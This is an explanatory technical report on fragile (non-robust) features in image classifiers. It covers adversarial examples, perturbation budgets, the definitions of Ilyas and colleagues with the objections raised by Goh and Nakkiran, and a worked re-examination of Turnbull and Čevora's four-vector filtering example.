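# Fragile features in image classifiers

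## Features, filters, pooling and neighbourhoods

A fragile feature is a measurement of an image that agrees with the correct label on the images a classifier has seen, but that a slight change to the image can reverse. The idea grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern that looks like noise to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original photograph correctly but labelled the altered one a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, which is too little for a person to notice. The pair of pictures became a stock illustration, reprinted in reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images,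 Graphs and Text* (2019). Patterson's lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples*, give GoogLeNet's confidence as 58% for "panda" before the change and 99% for "gibbon" after it. Fragile features are one explanation of how such a small change to an image can change its label.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually integers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Much of the research on fragile features uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Each image is 32 pixels square, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, has 150,528. Researchers often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so that one step on the old scale becomes 1/255, or about 0.004.

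*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an image and returns one number. This definition is deliberately broad. It includes the value of the top left pixel, the average brightness of the picture, and a score for how furry the thing in the picture looks, if someone can compute one.

A classifier, in the same framework, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and checks whether the total is above or below zero:

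C(x) = sign(b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …)

Suppose a classifier uses two features and answers "cat" when their weighted total plus b is above zero and "dog" when it is below. On a photograph x, the features are 1.2 and −0.5. With weights of 2 and 1 and b = −0.4, the result is 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.5, so the answer is "cat". If a small change to the photograph lowered the first feature to 0.3 and left the second unchanged, the result would be −0.3 and the answer would be "dog".

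With ten labels instead of two, the classifier computes ten totals and picks the label with the largest. The simplest version applies the weights directly to the pixels, and Maji (2026) draws it as a grid of 10 × 3,072 weights, with one row for each label. A deep network puts many layers of computation between the pixels and the final totals, and the features that enter those totals are the outputs of its second-to-last layer. Training, rather than a person, determines these features by adjusting the whole network until it labels the training images correctly.

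### Filters, stride and pooling

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which build their features from filters. A filter is a small set of weights. The network places it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at that position, and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation.

MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of course notes, uses the filter (−1, +1), which subtracts from each pixel the pixel to its left. Take the row

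0 0 1 1 1 0

and put an extra 0 in front so that the first pixel has a left neighbour. The responses are

0 0 1 0 0 −1

The filter measures edges by giving 1 where the row turns from dark to bright, −1 where it turns from bright to dark, and 0 where nothing changes. Each of the six responses is a feature in the sense above because it is a number that depends on the image.

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that only a few pixels contribute to each response and that a filter uses the same weights at every position. A filter that covers a 5 × 5 patch of a colour image has only 75 weights, whereas a weighted sum over a whole CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072. A network applies many filters in parallel, usually replaces the negative responses with zero, and passes the results to further filters. These can detect arrangements of edges, and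 later filters can detect combinations of those arrangements.

Stride is the step between positions where the network keeps a response. The network keeps every response at a stride of 1 and every second one at a stride of 2. With a stride of 2, the six responses above shrink to 0 1 0, and the −1 at the right-hand end disappears.

Pooling replaces a patch of responses by a single number, usually the largest (max pooling) or the average (average pooling). Take the row

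1 5 2 2 0 4

and pool it in pairs. Max pooling gives 5 2 4, and average pooling gives 3 2 2. Pooling in separate pairs is the same as taking the maximum over every pair of neighbours, overlapping ones included, which gives 5 5 2 2 4, and then keeping every second result. So ordinary pooling has a stride hidden in it.

Dumoulin and Visin write that pooling makes a network insensitive to small movements of the image. That is the reason many people give for using it, and it holds only roughly. The MIT notes warn that a small shift can change the pooled output substantially whenever the stride is more than 1. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) has a case simple enough to check by eye, a row that gets steadily brighter:

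0 1 2 3 4 5

Max pooling the row 0 1 2 3 4 5 in pairs gives 1 3 5. If the row moves one place to the left and becomes 1 2 3 4 5 6, the same pooling gives 2 4 6, so every output has changed instead of moving with the image. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) traces this to the results that pooling discards. The maximums over all adjacent pairs, including overlapping ones, do move with the image, but pooling keeps only every second maximum, at fixed positions. This is a case of aliasing.

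### What counts as a nearby image

Whether a feature is fragile depends on the neighbourhood, the set of images that count as close to a given image. Researchers define this set in several ways.

Most studies allow small changes to the pixel values, up to a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε. They measure this budget on one of two scales. An L∞ ("L-infinity") budget limits how far any single value may move. An L2 budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 values may rise or fall by up to 8 steps out of 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses this budget and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it uses an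 L∞ budget of 4/255.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, allow different changes to an image. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly over the image can move each value by only a little more than 2/255. But an attacker who puts it all on one value can move that value by half the range from black to white, far more than the L∞ budget permits. A feature can therefore be fragile under one budget and robust under the other.

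A neighbourhood size of 8/255 does not suit every dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues had a principled argument for a smaller size: an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes below that. This argument does not cover changes as large as 8/255. Croce and colleagues justify those on the grounds that the true label should stay the same throughout the neighbourhood. By that criterion, the right size depends on the images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 0.3 for MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under much larger changes. They also note that the test stops making sense past 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey that no classifier can label correctly.

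Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum of pixel values to explain why a change of 8/255 per value can matter. If each value rises by ε where its weight is positive and falls by ε where its weight is negative, every change pushes the total the same way. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the total grows by ε × m × n. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about 96 times the size of an average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are all about equally large, random changes typically move the total by less than twice the size of an average weight, so the chosen pattern moves it about 55 times as far as noise that looks much like it. Shifting each pixel value by 0.25 in this way raised the error rate of a classifier based on such a sum from 1.6% to 99% on handwritten 3s and 7s.

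A deep network has no single list of weights that shows the worst change, and attackers can't try every possible image, since the 8/255 neighbourhood of one CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17 to the power 3,072 of them. Instead, they use the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the classifier's error. The panda image was changed by a single step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard search, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and resets any value that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

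Adversarial training, the main remedy, runs such a search on every training image and then adjusts the classifier to give the altered image its original label. It looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over the training images. Here L is the error on the altered image x + δ, y is the correct label for the original image x, and the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget.

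PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy it measures, the share of images a classifier still gets right under attack, is an upper bound that a better search may lower. This hardly matters for classifiers without adversarial training, because their robust accuracy is already near zero. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. It mislabelled 4.11% of the unaltered test images, and 99.8% after a set of attacks had altered them within 8/255.

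A second kind of neighbourhood consists of small shifts, for example all the images that result from moving the picture by one pixel. To a person, such a shift is an even smaller change than faint noise, but it can change pixel values far more. If the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 moves one place to the right, it becomes 0 0 0 1 1 0, and two pixels change by the full range of the scale, about 32 times what the 8/255 budget allows. A feature that survives every small change of pixel values may therefore still fail when the picture moves by one pixel, so the two neighbourhoods need separate experiments. One-pixel shifts are easy to test exhaustively because there are only eight, counting diagonals.

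The third neighbourhood consists of slightly different crops (windows cut out of a larger photograph). In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) took 500 ImageNet photographs and ran three well-known classifiers on every square window of a given size. Without adding any noise, they checked whether the answer switched between right and wrong when the window moved by one pixel or shrank by two. For ResNet, the most sensitive of the three, at least one way of shrinking the window by two pixels switched the answer for nearly 2% of windows whose side was 80% of the image's shorter side, and for nearly 8% of windows whose side was 20% of it.

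When an object moves across a plain black background, all of its pixels stay in the picture, but when the crop window moves, one row or column of pixels drops out and a new one comes in at the opposite side. Srivastava and colleagues found that much larger pooling regions made a CIFAR-10 network almost insensitive to an object's position on a black background, but did little to stop its predictions from changing when the crop moved.

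### Where the term comes from

The idea of a fragile feature goes back to Ilyas and colleagues, who called it a non-robust feature. They proposed that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to predict the label, even on new images, but that people cannot see and a small change to the image can reverse. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not favour a cat's ears over an invisible pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. The proposal would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data. Earlier researchers had tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by spaces with thousands of dimensions or by accidents in the training data.

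They did not say that every adversarial example arises this way, and they cite a researcher who built some that do not. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) describe the theory as widely accepted, but argue that it overlooks attacks that do not directly use such features and that the two kinds need separate treatment.

In 2022, Walter and colleagues used the word "fragile" for the features that Ilyas and colleagues had described in 2019. They explained it as picking up "spurious correlations", which fits the original proposal badly because its central claim was that these correlations hold on images the network has never seen.

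*Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task itself* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) also uses the word "fragile". It opens with the example of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after a faint overlay is added. Turnbull and Čevora credit Ilyas and colleagues with showing that image classifiers can pick up fragile features, which they describe as correlating with the label "at a point but not everywhere in a neighbourhood around this point". They evidently mean that the feature indicates the correct label for the image itself but the wrong one for some nearby image. The wording is loose, because a single point has only one image, one feature value and one label, and a correlation needs many of each.

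## What makes a feature fragile

Turnbull and Čevora loosely describe fragile features in terms of a correlation "at a point". This does not settle which features count as fragile, because correlation needs a sample. Their conclusion instead describes fragile features as statistically significant at some point and much less so nearby, but significance also needs a sample. There are two ways to repair the description, and the same feature can be fragile under one but not the other.

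Suppose there are two labels, cat (y = +1) and dog (y = −1), and the sign of a feature f serves as a guess at the label. The guess is right whenever y·f(x) is positive. The simpler repair looks at one image and gives up the word "correlation". It calls f reversible at an image x if f has the right sign there but the wrong sign at some image in the neighbourhood:

y·f(x) > 0, but y·f(x + δ) < 0 for some allowed change δ

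The drawback of this fix is that whether a feature is reversible depends as much on the image as on the feature. A faint pattern can hardly change a picture's average brightness, but it can still reverse that feature in any image close enough to the dividing line.

The definition that later papers build on comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who average over all the images and labels that the data source produces. They first shift and rescale every feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

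E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average. The rescaling stops anyone from making a feature look more useful by multiplying it by ten. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, it also turns the average into the ordinary correlation coefficient, which cannot exceed 1. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where δ ranges over the changes allowed for that image. (Ilyas and colleagues write "inf" for "min", to cover cases where the values approach a lowest value without reaching it.) A useful feature is fragile, or in their words non-robust, if this second average is negative. Once every image has received its own worst change, the feature points on balance to the wrong label.

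An invented dataset of four images shows how the two repairs come apart.

| Image | f(x) | y·f(x) | Lowest y·f if a change can move f by 0.5 | Lowest y·f if a change can move f by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Cat B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Dog A | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Dog B | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Average | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Under both budgets, the feature is reversible only at Cat B and Dog B. But by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, it is robust under the smaller budget and fragile under the larger one, because their average depends on both how often the feature is wrong and how far wrong it is. The rest of this report uses "fragile" in their sense.

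Other papers vary the definition. For more than two labels, Crawford and colleagues let a feature return one score per label and average the score of the correct label, before and after the worst change. Their formula leaves out the rescaling, so under the formula alone, a feature that gives every label a score of 1 on every image would count as both useful and robust. They exclude such a feature in the text by requiring a statistical correlation with the data.

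*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test. It finds the change that most increases the whole classifier's error, then checks whether the feature still indicates the correct label. A different change may harm the feature more. If the classifier gives a feature almost no weight, altering that feature barely increases the error, so the test may leave it intact and an easily reversed feature can pass.

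### One change for each image, or one for all

Turnbull and Čevora reproduce the definition in their appendix and credit it to Ilyas and colleagues, but they print the two operations in the opposite order:

- Ilyas and colleagues: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)]
- Turnbull and Čevora: min over δ of E[y·f(x + δ)]

The original definition lets an attacker choose the worst change for each image, while the reprinted one requires the attacker to add a single pattern to every image in the dataset. The second attacker is much weaker, so any feature that is robust under the original definition is also robust under the reprinted one. The remaining question is how many features that are fragile under the original definition count as robust under the reprinted one.

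Among linear features, all of them do if the classes are balanced. A linear feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = a·x, where a is the list of weights and x is the image after subtracting the average image. For such a feature f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), and therefore

E[y·f(x + δ)] = E[y·f(x)] + f(δ)·E[y]

When there are as many cats as dogs, E[y] is zero, so the last term is zero however large δ is. A pattern that lowers the feature on cats lowers it equally on dogs, so the attacker's gain on the cats is offset by an equal loss on the dogs. In the four-image example, a pattern that lowers f by 1.0 everywhere changes y·f to 0.4 and −0.8 on the cats and to 2.4 and 1.2 on the dogs, and the average is still 0.8.

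So by the reprinted definition, every useful linear feature is robust at every budget. Even the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to tell 3s from 7s counts as robust, though its error rate rose to 99% under attack. If the classes are unbalanced, part of the effect of δ remains. With 60% cats, for example, E[y] is 0.2, so one fifth of f(δ) is left. A nonlinear feature can also fail the reprinted test if the same pattern reverses it on both cats and dogs.

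One pattern can work on many images of the same class. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple model with two classes and a flat boundary between them. As the number of dimensions grows, a change that pushes one point clearly across the boundary becomes almost certain to push any other point of that class across as well. Because the boundary is flat, the same change moves points of the other class farther from it on their own side.

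The swap looks like a copying error. The body of Turnbull and Čevora's paper never uses the formula, so the arguments there don't depend on it.

### An exact formula for linear features

Under the original definition, linear features have an exact answer, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived in a few lines. Let s be the standard deviation of a·x over the data, so that f(x) = a·x/s has variance 1. Adding a change gives

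y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·(a·δ)/s

Only the last term depends on δ. Whenever the budget allows δ it also allows −δ, so the factor y makes no difference to how low that term can go. Its lowest value is −ε·‖a‖\*/s, where ‖a‖\* is the most that a change of size 1 can move a·x. Averaging over the data gives

robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖\*/s

The first term is the correlation with the label and the second is a penalty for fragility. For an L∞ budget, ‖a‖\* is the sum of the weights with their signs removed. For an L2 budget it is the length of the weight vector. (The formula ignores the fact that pixel values cannot go below black or above white, which restricts real attacks a little.)

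In the L2 case, if the weight vector a is scaled to length 1, the penalty is ε/s, where s is the spread of the images in the direction a. At a budget ε of 0.5, a direction with a spread of 2 has a penalty of 0.25, and a direction with a spread of 0.1 has a penalty of 5. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, every linear feature whose spread is smaller than the budget is fragile, however useful it is.

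Ilyas and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in a different way, by analysing two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points. They traced the vulnerability of an ordinarily trained classifier to a mismatch between the distance measure implied by the spread of the data and the L2 distance that limits the attacker. For a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the clouds spread equally in all directions.

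Goh then looked for useful fragile features in real photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Patterns of fine detail were less robust under an L2 budget, but they were also less useful, and no candidate stood out as both useful and fragile. Goh therefore had to build such features by combining the candidates, in two ways.

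### Many weak features combined

One construction adds up all the features below some level of robustness, after flipping signs so that each agrees with the label on average. Each feature alone is nearly useless for predicting the label. If their errors are independent enough, the errors cancel in the sum while the small agreements with the label accumulate.

Goh took the idea from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which uses a simple model. For example, 10,000 measurements might each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Predicting the class from the sign of a single measurement is right about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same two means, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts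 every measurement by 0.06 toward the other class, the average for each class lands where the other's used to be, and accuracy falls below 1%. The model also contains one strong feature, which a change of 0.06 barely affects. It equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.

Goh's formula gives these values for the three features at an L∞ budget of 0.06:

| Feature | Correlation with the label | Penalty | Robust usefulness |
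|---|---|---|---|
| One weak measurement | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak measurements | 0.95 | 1.90 | −0.95 |
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Averaging multiplies the correlation and the penalty by the same factor, about 32. The weak measurements were already fragile at this budget before averaging, which makes them useful enough that a classifier trained for accuracy alone will rely on them.

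Goh considered this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and researchers still model fragile features this way. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), a paper on how networks pack more features into a layer than it has units, uses artificial data because the experiment requires knowing in advance which features are robust. The data contains many faint fragile features and a few strong robust ones, which the paper calls an approximation.

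### A robust feature mixed with a useless one

Goh's other construction is a bigger problem for the definition. It mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile feature unrelated to the label.

Suppose one feature measures position along a direction in which the images have a spread of 2, and its correlation with the label is 0.8. An L2 budget of 0.5 gives it a penalty of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, so its robust usefulness is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. A second feature measures position along a perpendicular direction, in which the spread is only 0.1, and it is unrelated to both the label and the first feature. With both features scaled to variance 1, the sum of 0.8 times the first and 0.6 times the second also has variance 1. This mixture has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the label, but its penalty is about 3.0, nearly all of it from the second feature, so its robust usefulness is about −2.4.

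The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful fragile feature, even though only its robust part helps predict the label. In 2019, Goh described finding a concise definition that separates such mixtures from combinations of weak features as an open problem.

Ilyas and colleagues accept in their paper, citing Goh, that the definition allows such mixtures. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree but answer that their experiments show more than the definition can express. They had altered images until a classifier gave them a wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels, and it did well on ordinary photographs. If the fragile features had been mixtures, the alteration would have flipped only the useless part. The new classifier would then have learned to connect the robust part with the wrong label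 and would have failed on ordinary photographs.

This is a good answer for the networks Engstrom and colleagues trained, where mixtures cannot be the whole explanation. But it does not fix the definition, because there is still no formula for determining whether the fragile part of a single feature carries any information. They left finding one to future research.

### The objection that the definition is empty

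Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further than Goh and called the definition "vacuous", arguing that for every robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data.

To construct such a twin, let f be a robust feature, and let f′ equal f on every image that the data source can produce and −f on every other image. Correlation with the label depends only on images that the source produces, so f′ is exactly as useful as f. Suppose that each photograph has a neighbour that the source would never produce, such as the same photograph with a faint checkerboard over it. When each photograph is replaced by that neighbour, f stays mostly right because it is robust, whereas f′ has the opposite sign and becomes mostly wrong, so f′ is fragile. If every dataset with a robust feature also has a fragile one, then the presence of fragile features does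 not distinguish one such dataset from another.

Nakkiran also describes a case where ordinary training produces something very like a twin. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 photographs and are either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Average brightness separates black from white perfectly, even when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. An attacker could then flip its classification of almost every test image by changing each pixel by 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, and Nakkiran attributes the later fragility to fitting the wrong labels. As long as the trained network classifies most new images correctly,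 its output is a useful fragile feature by the definition, even though the difference between black and white images is not itself fragile.

One way to answer the objection is to limit which functions count as features. The twin of a linear feature is not linear, so if only linear features count, the objection no longer applies, and Goh's formula determines from the data and the budget whether each feature is fragile. For deep networks, the natural limit is to count only what a given kind of network learns from a given kind of training. The drawback is that fragility then depends on the network and its training as well as the data. Engstrom and colleagues come close to accepting this when they allow that some useful fragile features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

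In their reply to Nakkiran, they do not address the charge that the definition is vacuous, but their answer to Goh also helps here. If the altered images lie outside what the data source produces, f′ and −f are identical on them. A new classifier trained on those images would most likely learn the simpler −f, which gets ordinary photographs wrong. Their new classifiers got many ordinary photographs right, so artificial functions like f′ are a poor description of what the networks had learned. The objection to the definition is still valid, but it weakens the experiments much less.

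### Chosen changes and random noise

Fragility is defined by the worst allowed change, which can be extremely rare among all allowed changes. If the change is instead random noise with mean zero, the average penalty for a linear feature is zero, because y·f(δ) also has mean zero. The noise may still flip the feature's sign on particular images, but it has to be far stronger than a change chosen for that purpose.

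The worst L2 change points along the weight vector a. A random direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along a, so random noise must be about √d times as long to have the same effect. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, that factor is about 55, the same factor that separates chosen patterns from random ones in the pixel-sum calculation of Goodfellow and colleagues.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions. The classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the chosen change that flips its label. This ratio is lower than 50, the square root of 2,500, partly because the paper's criterion allows noise to flip the label at most 1% of the time.

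Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that deep networks behave similarly if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the image. They also studied a case between random noise and a full attack, where the attacker can search only within m randomly chosen directions. The change must then be √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case change, so an attacker with 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long. On four networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the measured lengths matched this prediction to within 10% on average. Fully random noise on ImageNet photographs must be about 400 times as long as the worst-case change. Noise strong enough to make a network label a cauliflower an artichoke was plainly visible, but the worst-case change that caused the same error was not.

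Sutton and colleagues compared chosen and random changes to CIFAR-10 images. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes and, for each image, searched for a small change that fooled the network. Then they tried 2,000 random changes per image at one, two, five and ten times the size of that change. On aeroplanes against cats, even the largest random changes rarely fooled the network, though a person could hardly make out the aeroplane under them. Sutton and colleagues describe such a classifier as "deterministically unstable" but "probabilistically stable".

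Their mathematical model has two balls of radius 1 whose centres lie 0.1 apart, with the boundary halfway between them. If points fill each ball evenly in 10,000 dimensions, their bounds imply that a deliberately chosen change of length 0.1 can flip the classification of all but about two points in a million. Random changes up to five times as long flip at most 0.4% of points.

Testing a network with random noise reveals little about whether it relies on fragile features. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured probabilistic robustness, the chance that a label stays correct under random changes, for a ResNet-18 with 94.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 20-step PGD attack reduced that accuracy to 0.0%. Under random noise of up to 0.03 per value, close to the usual attack limit of 8/255, the network was still right 97.64% of the time on images that it had labelled correctly. Stronger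 noise caused more errors, lowering this figure to 76.19% at 0.08 and 47.07% at 0.12. A second network, trained on noisy images, scored 99.12% at 0.03, but its accuracy under the same PGD attack was only 0.05%.

Mouton and colleagues point out that features that are fragile under attack are not necessarily fragile under blurring, contrast changes or JPEG compression, which also affect real images. They tested whether the two kinds of fragility go together. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue microscope images, such corruptions cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 88.55% to 24.89%, and an adversarially trained network's from 76.08% to 45.78%. On four of their five medical datasets, the adversarially trained network did best on corrupted images, which suggests that fragile features often fail under ordinary damage too, although the definition does not require it.

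### Fragile features and spurious features

A spurious feature correlates with the label but is not part of what the label describes. The usual example, also given in *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), is a background that a classifier uses to recognise an object. Engstrom and colleagues mention a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs.

By the definition above, greenness is a robust feature if it is measured as the average of all the green values in the picture. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can change each value, and therefore the average, by at most 0.031. If the average green value has a standard deviation of 0.15 across photographs and a correlation of 0.5 with "frog", the penalty is 0.031/0.15, or about 0.21, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.29. A perturbation this small cannot remove the green from a meadow, but a classifier that relies on greenness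 will still miss a frog on a pavement and may call a horse in a meadow a frog.

Like the average of 10,000 weak measurements, greenness is an average over many values, but it is less fragile because its spread s in Goh's formula is larger. The noise in the weak measurements was independent, so it cancelled and left their average with a very small spread. The green values in a meadow rise and fall together from one photograph to the next, so their average varies widely and a small change to the pixels hardly matters.

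A feature can be fragile without being spurious. For example, a faint texture that comes from a cat's fur could predict "cat" on any new photograph because it has a real connection with the animal, even though a small change to the picture can erase it.

Training a classifier to resist adversarial changes can make it rely more on spurious features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied linear regression on artificial data with known spurious features. Adversarial training with an L2 budget, or with an L1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, increased the model's reliance on the spurious features. With an L∞ budget, this happened only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the genuine ones. Scale may matter because, by Goh's formula, a feature that varies more is harder to reverse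 within a fixed budget, whether or not it is spurious. Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness as long as they persist in the test data. They conclude that spurious correlations don't fully explain adversarial vulnerability.

The literature often uses the word "shortcut" for both ideas. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds no agreed definition and lists three in use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that an attacker can easily reverse. A green background is a shortcut by the first two definitions but not the third.

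## How simple filters produce fragile features

Turnbull and Čevora trace fragile features to filtering and write that they can arise "from even very simple types of filtering". This is true, but their example does not work. Three other models, each small enough to work through by hand, show how it happens.

### The four-vector example

Turnbull and Čevora compare each point (x, y) in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1 with four fixed vectors that act as filters. The first number in each vector is 1/2, 2/3, 1/3 or 1/4, and the second is whatever brings the sum to 1, so the last vector is (1/4, 3/4). Each point can represent a two-pixel image, and they colour it according to the vector that matches it best. They report regions where the colours are "dense in each other", meaning that every neighbourhood of a point, however small, contains a point with a different best match. If real filters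 behaved like this, arbitrarily small changes to some images would change which filter matches them best.

The paper's text and caption give different rules for choosing the winning vector. The text chooses the one with the largest dot product, which is x times the vector's first number plus y times its second. A filter in a convolutional network does the same calculation with the pixels under it. The caption chooses the vector at the smallest L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates.

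The dot product is quick to work out. Every vector has the form (t, 1 − t), where t is its first number. The vector's dot product with the point is

t·x + (1 − t)·y = y + t·(x − y)

If x is larger than y, the score rises with t, so the vector with the largest t, (2/3, 1/3), wins. If y is larger, the vector with the smallest t, (1/4, 3/4), wins. The other two vectors never win outright, though all four tie on the diagonal. The rule that networks use therefore splits the square into two solid triangles that meet along the diagonal, with no mixing.

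The L1 distance takes one more step. The distance from the point to the vector (t, 1 − t) is

|x − t| + |y − (1 − t)| = |t − x| + |t − (1 − y)|

The right-hand side is the distance along a number line from t to x, plus the distance from t to 1 − y. Every t that lies between those two numbers gives the same total, namely the gap between them. At the point (0.8, 0.9), the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.1. All four values of t lie between them, so all four distances are 0.7:

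| Vector | Distance from (0.8, 0.9) |
|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.300 + 0.400 = 0.7 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 0.133 + 0.567 = 0.7 |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 0.467 + 0.233 = 0.7 |
| (1/4, 3/4) | 0.550 + 0.150 = 0.7 |

The same thing happens at every point near (0.8, 0.9). All four vectors tie wherever x is at least 2/3 and y at least 3/4, and again wherever x is at most 1/4 and y at most 1/3. Each of these rectangles covers 1/12 of the square. Elsewhere, two or three vectors may share first place:

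| Vectors sharing first place | Share of the square |
|---|---|
| Four | 6/36 |
| Three | 5/36 |
| Two | 8/36 |
| One (no tie) | 17/36 |

At least two vectors therefore tie for first place on 19/36 of the square, a little more than half.

Wolfram's *Set of Points Equidistant from Two Points in Taxicab Geometry* explains that, under the L1 distance, the points equally far from two given points usually form a zigzag line. If the two given points lie on a 45-degree slope, however, the equidistant points fill two infinite square-cornered regions joined by a line segment. All four of Turnbull and Čevora's vectors lie on the line x + y = 1, which has such a slope, so every pair of them produces these regions. Byrne, Fekete and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Location Problems*, studied a game in which two players place shops in a rectangle and each scores the area closer to their own shops.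 They had to allow for "neutral zones", equidistant regions that neither player wins.

When several entries share the smallest value, the Python numerical library NumPy picks the first, so with exact arithmetic a tie would give each of the two rectangles one solid colour instead of a mixture. But computers round numbers, and 1/3 and 2/3 have no exact binary form. Python's tutorial page *Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains that the same is true of most decimal fractions and that every operation can add a new rounding error, so 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 does not equal 0.3.

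Rounding error therefore probably decides the colours in the tied regions, though confirming this would require the code that drew the figure. The effect is easy to reproduce at single points. At (0.1, 0.1), all four distances should be 0.8. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the distances for (1/2, 1/2) and (1/4, 3/4) come out as 0.8, but the other two come out as 0.7999999999999999, so NumPy would choose (2/3, 1/3), the first of that pair. At (0.1, 0.2), all four should be 0.7, but the distance for (1/4, 3/4) comes out slightly larger than the other three, which tie, so NumPy would choose (1/2, 1/2).

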